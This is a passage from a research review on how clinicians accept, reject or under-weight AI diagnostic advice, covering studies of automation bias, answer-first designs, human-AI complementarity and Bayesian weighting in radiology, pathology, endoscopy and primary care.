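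Radiologists might well respond differently to an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Someone who sees an error in every third or fourth case has many more chances to become suspicious than someone who sees one a month. On that reasoning, the experiment understates how often radiologists would follow a wrong suggestion from a good system. The kind of error also matters. A real AI may fail on ambiguous images, where the radiologist is also unsure, or it may make a strange mistake that any radiologist would catch. Planted errors don't show how often each kind happens.

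Patients can benefit from AI support even though radiologists can be susceptible to its wrong suggestions. Sánchez's review describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Unlike the study by Dratsch and colleagues, which measured what happens when the advice is wrong, MASAI measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice in one screening programme.

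### Deference to AI or to any advice

Dratsch and colleagues labelled every suggestion as coming from an AI, so their results cannot show whether the label mattered. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had tested this earlier, in *Do as AI say* (2021), with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant judged eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a system called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. They described both as performing as well as experts. Human experts had prepared all of the advice.

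Six of the eight suggestions were accurate and two were wrong. The wrong ones were chosen at random for each participant, so every X-ray appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. This rules out the possibility, left open in the mammogram study, that the images with wrong advice were simply harder. Accuracy was still about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice among the radiologists, and about 38 points lower among the other physicians.

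Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses or to those of the other physicians. This is another case where clinicians' opinion of advice didn't match how readily they followed it. Gaube and colleagues conclude that people tended to agree with advice whatever its source.

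The averages conceal large differences between individuals:

| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one | 44% | 41% |
| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |

Radiologists therefore rejected about half of the wrong suggestions, and the other physicians about 38%. These figures may overstate how well both groups did, because Gaube and colleagues scored a physician as correct for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one.

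The physicians in this experiment accepted at least half of the wrong suggestions without first seeing a run of correct advice, so over-reliance does not require a favourable impression built up over ten cases. However, they were first given a flattering description of the source, which may have had a similar effect. They may also have taken less care than they would with a patient, since the study was online, took 10 to 15 minutes and offered a raffle as the reward.

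If physicians defer to advice in general, the term "automation bias" overstates automation's role. But AI does change when and how often they receive advice. Gaube and colleagues note that a physician typically asks a colleague after a first look at the case, whereas software can provide advice on every case at the start. The physician may then look for findings that fit the suggestion.

### How far clinical experience protects

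In both experiments, the people with more expertise resisted wrong advice better. The newer studies mostly have similar results, but the strength of their evidence varies widely.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the sharpest contrast when it tested ADIS, software that highlights sentences in a child's medical notes, matches them to the official criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software's help, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. When the software was right, trainees made the right decision 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%. When it was wrong, trainees never made the right decision, while fully trained clinicians did so 67% of the time.

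The 0% comes from four decisions, and the 67% from six. If the four right decisions had been distributed at random among those ten, trained clinicians would have made all four about 7% of the time. The ten decisions concerned only two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's case saying that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six people who saw its suggestion followed it. Leroy and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a sign that experienced clinicians were sceptical of the software, sometimes too sceptical. That may be true, but the study is far too small to establish it.

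The best comparison of training levels used a task closer to the original mammogram one. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Each resident saw one of two versions of each case, with either a right or a wrong estimate. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77% of cases with right estimates and 45% with wrong ones. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, the figures were 91% and 89%.

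The junior residents made dangerous errors when the AI underestimated the risk in malignant cases, with their accuracy on the next step dropping from 92% to 48%. Wrong estimates barely affected the senior residents, but that result is harder to apply to a clinic. They read written descriptions of the findings, which leave much less to judgement than an image does. About half of the estimates were wrong, each by at least 33 percentage points. The senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was one out of five, so they had evidently noticed the errors. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse on actual mammograms.

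Experience may protect people because it makes them better at seeing the right answer, or because it makes them less willing to give way to advice they disagree with. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* offers some evidence for the second explanation. Nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, which supplies the baseline that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, as did very experienced readers. With the false mark on the screen, the inexperienced readers called only 7 of 30 unremarkable, while the very experienced readers still called 19 unremarkable. By this one measure, the two groups did equally well without the AI and differed only in how they responded to it.

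However, years in the profession are a poor guide to who will follow wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor anything else they measured significantly predicted who would accept wrong advice. In the mammogram study, the moderately experienced radiologists had more than twice as much mammography experience as the beginners, but were only five percentage points more accurate when the suggestions were wrong. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives their total experience as 5.4 years on average, compared with 2.8 for the beginners. A few extra years of general practice would therefore be a weak safeguard for a hospital to rely on.

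Experience may also help less when the AI misses a cancer than when it marks a false one, because the reader has no mark to inspect and dismiss. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also fixated less often on those cancers and looked at them for less time when using the AI. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained far more AI errors than normal screening would, but it directly compared reading with and without AI.

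## Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's

Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how their radiologists would have rated the mammograms without advice. Other researchers do this by having clinicians answer alone, then see the AI's answer and decide again. In most of the datasets below, clinicians lost more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. The procedure may contribute to this, since people can anchor on their first answer.

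### Measuring influence instead of agreement

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four studies of this kind. Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans, 21 medical professionals read 20 heart traces (ECGs), seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees judged up to 90 short endoscopy videos of the gut. The AI was right 70% to 80% of the time. The X-ray study used a working AI, and the other three simulated one. The paper reports 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions in total, although the four groups add up to 314 people. About 12,000 of the decisions come from the endoscopy study, so the pooled results mostly reflect that study.

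Final answers matched the AI's in 71% of MRI decisions and 81% of endoscopy decisions. That looks like strong influence, but the endoscopy group changed an answer to match the AI in only 7% of cases. Most of the agreement was there before anyone saw the advice. Campagner and colleagues therefore subtract it:

Influence index = agreement of final answers with the AI − agreement of first answers with the AI

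They correct both terms for chance, since two readers who call most scans normal will often agree by luck. The index was 0.13 for endoscopy, 0.18 for ECGs and 0.27 for X-rays. They report 0.00 for MRI, which is hard to reconcile with their subgroup values, all between 0.03 and 0.18.

The influence index rises when clinicians move towards the AI, even if the AI is wrong. Two further measures take correctness into account, using the four outcomes of disagreement defined earlier:

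Automation bias = odds of over-reliance ÷ odds of correct self-reliance

Self-anchoring bias = odds of under-reliance ÷ odds of correct AI reliance

In endoscopy, clinicians usually kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, but they also usually kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. In the first case, the odds of switching to the wrong answer (automation bias) were 0.21. In the second, the odds of keeping the wrong answer (self-anchoring bias) were 1.90. An outcome that occurs n times in N decisions has odds of n ÷ (N − n), so a value above 1 means that the harmful response was more common than the helpful one.

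The most ambitious measure is appropriate influence, which asks whether clinicians relied on the AI more sensibly than chance would predict:

Appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − AR) ÷ (1 − expected AR)

Appropriate reliance (AR) is the share of decisions in which the clinician responded well to the AI's advice. The score compares AR with the value expected if the clinician's and the AI's decisions were independent. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The scores were −0.59 for MRI, −0.22 for X-rays, −0.05 for endoscopy and 0.04 for ECGs.

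The definition of AR partly explains why these scores look alarming. When the clinician and the AI are both initially right, the decision counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises afterwards. A radiologist who is already certain and correct cannot become more confident, so the formula does not count her decision as appropriate, which makes the simpler counts a safer guide.

### Where clinicians held on to their first answer

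*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives such counts for the same four studies, with endoscopy split into three tasks. It adds a fifth study, in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a working AI. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | First answers right | AI right | Final answers right | Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong |
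|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46 of 284 (16%) | 202 of 223 (91%) |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 71 of 83 (86%) |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 38 of 47 (81%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 410 of 485 (85%) |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 184 of 534 (34%) | 336 of 397 (85%) |
| Endoscopy, colitis severity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 174 of 519 (34%) | 494 of 635 (78%) |
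| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 954 of 1,494 (64%) |

The MRI radiologists were the most reluctant to switch, correcting only 16% of their mistakes when the AI had the right answer. This was more reasonable than that figure suggests, because the AI was right in only 56% of the 507 readings where exactly one of the two was right. A radiologist who couldn't tell when the AI was right would have gained little by switching every time in these readings. The radiologists had some ability to tell, as 46 of the 67 switches they made in these readings were to the right answer.

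The colorectal study was the only one in which over-reliance caused more errors than under-reliance. The endoscopists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 540 times, and kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right 251 times. Their final answers were still more accurate than their first ones, because they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 827 times.

Less experienced clinicians moved further towards the AI in the ECG study. Novices changed 25% of their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and experts changed 6%. Campagner and colleagues found that novices' changes were also more often for the better, as expected when the AI is more accurate than the person it advises. In endoscopy there was little difference, with trainees changing 9% of their answers and specialists 8%.

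In 16 readings in the X-ray study, the orthopaedist and the AI were both right at first, but the orthopaedist then switched to a wrong answer. The usual measures of reliance leave out this reaction. Partly because of these switches, low-confidence orthopaedists changed their answers for the worse slightly more often than for the better. Campagner and colleagues suggest that people who doubt themselves may start to doubt an AI that agrees with them. However, the study had only seven readers, and its published counts cover 288 readings, while seven people reading 12 images once each would produce only 84.

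### Tumour-cell estimates two weeks apart

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with a working AI. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

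Pathologists need this percentage to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The researchers used a threshold of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

After seeing the AI's answer, experts crossed the threshold to agree with it in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38, or 7% of all assessments. The strict over-reliance rate defined earlier would be higher because its denominator is smaller.

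The AI still made estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. A tool can therefore reduce the average error even while leading clinicians to move more samples to the wrong side of a clinical threshold than to the right side.

Experts gave up a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. In those assessments, the mean error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, this difference could easily be due to chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance.

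They did find a significant rise in how far experts moved towards the AI. Their starting point was a standard measure from research on advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. In a separate regression for the final estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

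These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Pathologists who judge the same image twice often give two different numbers, and the adjusted measure counts any change as some movement towards the AI, even a change in the opposite direction. The regression has a related problem. Even without advice, an expert's second estimate would tend to be close to an accurate AI's, because both are estimating the same quantity. A control group that made both estimates without the AI would show how many of the 38 losses were ordinary inconsistency.

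### Radiographers who switched less and gained as much

In the radiography study described earlier, Rainey and colleagues asked participants for a diagnosis before showing them two kinds of AI feedback in turn. The first was a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the AI's result. Students said it changed their minds in 23.5% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 14.3%. After participants saw the AI's diagnosis, the share who switched rose to about a third among students and a fifth among radiographers.

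The qualified radiographers switched less but still benefited from good advice. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points over the whole sequence, compared with 13.0 for the students. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 9.6 for the students. These results are consistent with more selective switching, but the evidence is thin because the radiographers made only 39 final decisions with wrong advice, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the students' at any stage.

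Some participants kept their diagnosis but said the AI had made them reconsider it. Students reported this after 27.0% of the AI's diagnoses and radiographers after 12.9%. Counting only switched diagnoses would miss this effect, even though a clinician who has begun to doubt a diagnosis might order another scan or ask a colleague.

### Who goes first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether answering before seeing an AI's assessments changes how clinicians use them. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. One group saw the AI's assessments together with each X-ray. The other gave provisional answers first, then saw the AI's assessments and could revise.

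The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised an answer that differed from the AI's. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not take them longer overall.

Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once gained very little from it, even though it was more accurate than they were, because they accepted its errors along with its right answers. For critical or life-threatening findings, it made almost no difference whether they saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own, perhaps because they looked at those findings carefully enough to form their own view in either case.

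The gap in agreement may have arisen because radiologists who saw the AI's assessments immediately anchored on them, because those who answered first anchored on their own answers, or for both reasons. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, and it was small, with 19 people split between two groups. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay people. Answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, slightly improved accuracy in another, and made no difference in the third.

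This matters for every dataset in the table above, because clinicians answered first in all of them. If the AI's diagnosis had been on the screen from the start, as it is in much clinical software, the MRI radiologists might have accepted more than 16% of the right corrections, and more of the wrong ones too. A hospital that estimates over-reliance from answer-first studies may therefore underestimate it.

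A two-week gap between readings, as in the pathology study, reduces the first answer's influence on the second, but clinicians' answers can also vary between readings for reasons unrelated to the AI. Researchers can also randomly assign cases to be read with or without the AI. This design suits studies of repeated use too, but it doesn't show whether a clinician changed their answer on a particular case.

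Some designers want clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. If this makes clinicians harder to mislead, a hospital could require it as a safeguard, but it also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong. The safeguard makes most sense where the AI is less accurate than the clinician, or where accepting a wrong answer from the AI does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

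### When the team beats both members

Many researchers call complementary performance synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi work out what it requires for yes-or-no questions, with the clinicians' first answers standing for the human alone. Cases where the first answer, the AI and the final answer are all right add equally to every score, so they cancel out. What remains is:

Final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct self-reliance − under-reliance + G − L

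Final accuracy − first-answer accuracy = correct AI reliance − over-reliance + G − L

Each term is a share of all cases. G is the share in which the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong but the clinician's final answer was right. L is the share in which both were right but the clinician's final answer was wrong. The team shows complementary performance exactly when both differences are positive.

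If clinicians never change an answer that the AI agrees with, G and L are zero and the conditions become simple. To beat the AI, clinicians must keep right answers against wrong advice more often than they keep wrong answers against right advice. The paper calls this Human Correction. To beat their own first answers, they must switch from wrong to right on the AI's advice more often than from right to wrong, which the paper calls Algorithmic Correction.

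For the MRI study, with G and L included, the first difference is (202 − 238 + 1 − 11) ÷ 1,548, or −3 percentage points. The second is (46 − 21 + 1 − 11) ÷ 1,548, or +1 percentage point. The AI helped the radiologists a little, but the AI alone would have given patients more correct diagnoses.

Algorithmic Correction held in all seven datasets, so the AI always improved on the clinicians' first answers. Human Correction held only in the three datasets that also had complementary performance: spinal X-rays, colitis severity and colorectal lesions. In the colitis task, the final answers beat the clinicians' first answers by less than two points.

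In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the counts suggest that the teams fell short because clinicians refused so many of its right corrections. Clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. In three of the four, the team would still have been less accurate than the AI if clinicians had never given up a right answer. The MRI team would have been more accurate than the AI if it had accepted 47 more of the 238 right corrections it refused, provided that it accepted no more wrong ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, who reported these counts, instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

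The conditions describe what happened after someone has established the right answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a clinician can't use them to decide what to do with the next patient. They add that a team can meet the conditions with a tiny gain that takes a great deal of extra time, or by doing slightly better than two members who both perform poorly.

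The largest earlier survey found that people and AI working together seldom do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks in which people chose between set options, as they do in most diagnostic studies.

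When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

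A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on, as the earlier calculation of team accuracy showed. AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023, so AI probably now outperforms clinicians on more tasks.

Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants the right answer. Studies that gave this feedback tended to show better combined performance, but the difference was tentative and came from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways.

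## Radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight

In most of the answer-first studies, clinicians lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Most of those studies recorded only which answer a clinician chose, so they could not show how much the advice should have changed her judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked 227 radiologists for probabilities and compared each change in their estimates with the change that the evidence justified. The figures here come from the August 2026 version of the paper, which first appeared in 2023.

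### Chest X-rays with and without patient history

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Each X-ray appeared alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, can change a diagnosis. For example, an opaque patch on the lung probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI, a 2019 academic system called CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding but did not use the history. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

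The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each condition, and saw no patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam each read the same 60 patients' cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, the other 35 radiologists each read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then with it. The Vietnamese radiologists' assessments moved towards CheXpert's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the two-week gap seems to have kept earlier predictions from influencing later readings.

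Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the probabilities that five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai gave for each finding, and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

### A more accurate AI that did not help on average

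By the experts' standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with a radiologist's own estimates would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, so using both could have improved accuracy.

Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates closer to them, from an average of 21 percentage points away to 17. But the estimates became no more accurate. With only the X-ray, they were 22.6 points away from the experts' verdict on average. Patient history reduced this error by 0.9 points. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and slowed the radiologists by about 4%.

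Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in this average. Radiologists who saw CheXpert's prediction made better estimates when it gave a probability close to zero, but worse ones when it was unsure and gave a middling probability. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would not do worse on average with more information, because she could give uncertain predictions as little weight as they deserved.

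The weight radiologists should have given CheXpert depends partly on who defines the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues also used the participants' own pooled judgements, made without the AI, as the standard. CheXpert then outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists, and access to it increased their error by 0.8 or 1.9 points, depending on whether the pooled judgements drew on patient history. That standard favours unaided radiologists because it includes the mistakes they share. When the standard was the experts' average probability, without the 50% cut-off, access to the AI reduced error by 0.6 points. The average benefit was not large under any of these standards.

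### How far an estimate should move

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior belief with new evidence. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. With a weight added for the AI, the rule is:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the radiologist's estimate before she sees the AI's prediction, and the posterior odds are her estimate afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI gives that prediction for patients with the finding as for patients without it. When b = 1, the radiologist gives the prediction full weight and follows Bayes' rule.

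Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. If she gives the prediction full weight, her new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies by the square root of 6, so her new odds are about 0.61, a probability of about 38%.

Agarwal and colleagues added another weight, d, on the radiologist's own log odds. They estimated both weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at a probability of 32% instead of 60%. The researchers call it automation neglect when a person gives the AI less weight than their own judgement.

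Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it cannot explain why radiologists did worse with uncertain predictions. A radiologist who gives her own evidence full weight and the AI's too little still adjusts her assessment in the right direction. The adjustment may be too small to lead her to the right decision, but whenever it does change her decision, Bayes' rule would have changed it too. Agarwal and colleagues prove this formally and conclude that the radiologists must also have been making another mistake.

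### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologist and the AI use the same image, so their assessments rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a finding before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the X-ray shows a shadow six times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. The radiologist sees the shadow and correctly raises her estimate to 60%. The AI's prediction also has a likelihood ratio of 6, but only because of the same shadow. It adds nothing to what she knows, so she should stay at 60%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds of 1.5 by 6 again and reaches 9, or 90%. Even if she gave it half weight, she would reach 79%.

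A radiologist who ignores the overlap can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. The two main findings were present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% is by itself mild evidence that the finding is there. But if she has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI's prediction from the same image is only 30%, she may have reason to lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that when CheXpert's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them.

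The researchers call this mistake signal dependence neglect. To test for it, they compared the AI's evidence alone with what it added to the radiologist's own evidence, and sorted the radiologists' assessments by the result. Negative numbers in the table mean that error fell.

| The AI's evidence taken alone | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
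| Points the right way, without overstating what it adds | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Points the right way, but overstates what it adds | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to an increase of 0.2 points, close to the average effect of zero in the whole experiment. The ideal user's error would have fallen by about 7.7 points, although part of that improvement may come from correcting biases in the radiologists' own estimates.

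Radiologists are partly right to give the AI's prediction a low weight, because it repeats some of what they already know. But the right weight varies from case to case. A radiologist who always uses the same weight gives the AI too much weight when it repeats what she has seen, and too little when it has detected something she missed.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists favoured their own judgement. In one check, Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' estimates for a habit of stating probabilities too high or too low. The model in which radiologists ignored overlap still fitted best, but the weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist.

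### Whether experience with AI tools predicted who benefited

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which radiologists benefited in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a *Nature Medicine* paper that covers 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. The effect of the AI ranged across radiologists from 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less. On the broad question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points more error to 5.6 points less.

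Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who benefited, either alone or in combination. Of the 136 radiologists who answered the survey, 73 had used AI tools in radiology before, according to Rajpurkar's *Reporting Summary* (2024), the methods checklist for the paper. Yu and colleagues used all three characteristics to divide the radiologists into those expected to benefit more and those expected to benefit less. The first group's error fell by 0.07 points and the second group's by 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

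The survey question was about AI tools in general, so it also did not measure familiarity with CheXpert. Everyone in the experiment had seen the same 50 examples, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when people use one system for a long time.

Skill did not predict the benefit either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly a third of a point of benefit. But anyone who does unusually badly on a set of cases through bad luck will tend to do better on the next reading, with or without an AI. The relationship was no longer significant when they measured skill and benefit on separate cases. Radiologists who were better without the AI were generally still better with it.

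The same effect, known as regression to the mean, may exaggerate some of Agarwal and colleagues' results. They found that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. They also used the unaided estimates to sort the assessments in the table above. Their finding that uncertain AI predictions did harm is more reliable, because they based it on cases sorted by the AI's prediction rather than the radiologist's answer.

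How well radiologists know their own accuracy may matter more than their experience. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the radiologists' data and found larger gains among those whose beliefs about their own accuracy were closer to the truth.

### An AI and a urine test with the same accuracy

CheXpert's predictions varied in strength and overlapped with what radiologists saw, so it was hard to estimate how much weight the predictions should get. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) set the accuracy of the advice themselves. In late 2025, 372 primary care physicians in Denmark judged six vignettes of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a positive or negative result. For some physicians the result came from a dipstick, a urine test they all knew,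 and for others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records and the dipstick result.

The researchers told both groups that their test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but by only 10.9 after an AI result, which is 41% less. Most of the difference came from physicians who disregarded the AI almost completely. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians barely changed their estimates in most vignettes, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. Assuming these physicians made no changes at all, the others would have changed their estimates by an average of 16.5 points with the AI and 19.8 with the dipstick.

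Huang and colleagues report that when physicians were asked what they had considered, those who used the AI tended to mention its accuracy or its extra data, while those who disregarded it tended to mention general scepticism or a lack of transparency. Nobody mentioned legal liability. Physicians who were familiar with generative AI were no more likely to use the tool than those who weren't, but physicians in clinics with more email and video consultations were more likely to use it.

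With the AI, the physicians also failed to account for a negative result being stronger evidence than a positive one. A positive result is twice as likely in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80% against 40%), while a negative result is three times as likely in uninfected patients (60% against 20%). A physician who thinks infection is 50% likely should therefore raise that estimate to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one. Physicians accounted for this difference when they used the dipstick. With the AI, they changed their estimates by about the right amount after a positive result but too little after a negative one, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

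In three further vignettes, physicians saw both the AI and dipstick results, which always agreed. The researchers told half of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, but this group still changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the results were independent. For a patient with a 20% chance of infection, a positive AI result should raise the probability to 33%, and a dipstick result that the AI has already used should not change it further. A physician who counts the dipstick again, at the accuracy stated to those who had used the AI earlier, reaches 41%.

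Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, found that labelling advice as an AI's made no significant difference to physicians' diagnoses. But they compared an AI with a human colleague, whereas the Danish study compared one with a test that physicians had used for years. Physicians in the Danish study may have distrusted the AI because it was an AI, or only because it was new. Comparing the AI with an unfamiliar laboratory test of the same stated accuracy would have separated the two explanations. Some caution was also reasonable, because the AI used diagnoses and prescriptions that the physicians could partly see for themselves, while the dipstick gave them a new measurement.

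### How under-weighting and over-reliance coexist

A clinician can give an AI too little weight on average and still make some mistakes by following it. One reason is that a small change in the clinician's estimate of the probability can reverse a close decision. The radiologists' recommendations implied that the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. Someone with that view should recommend follow-up when the probability of a finding is above one in three.

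Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 28% and plans no follow-up. The AI then gives a wrong prediction with a likelihood ratio of 6. If she gives it a weight of only 0.26 and keeps her own estimate at full weight, she moves to 38% and orders an unnecessary test. A colleague who started at 10% would move to 15% and change nothing. Both gave the AI too little weight, but the first radiologist still over-relied on it in the sense that its error changed her patient's care.

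An average can also hide differences between physicians. If half of a hospital's physicians ignore the AI and the other half follow it completely, the average weight they give it is 0.5, but half of them accept every mistake it makes. The Danish results somewhat resemble this example. About a third of physicians disregarded the tool, and the rest responded to it almost as they would to a dipstick test.

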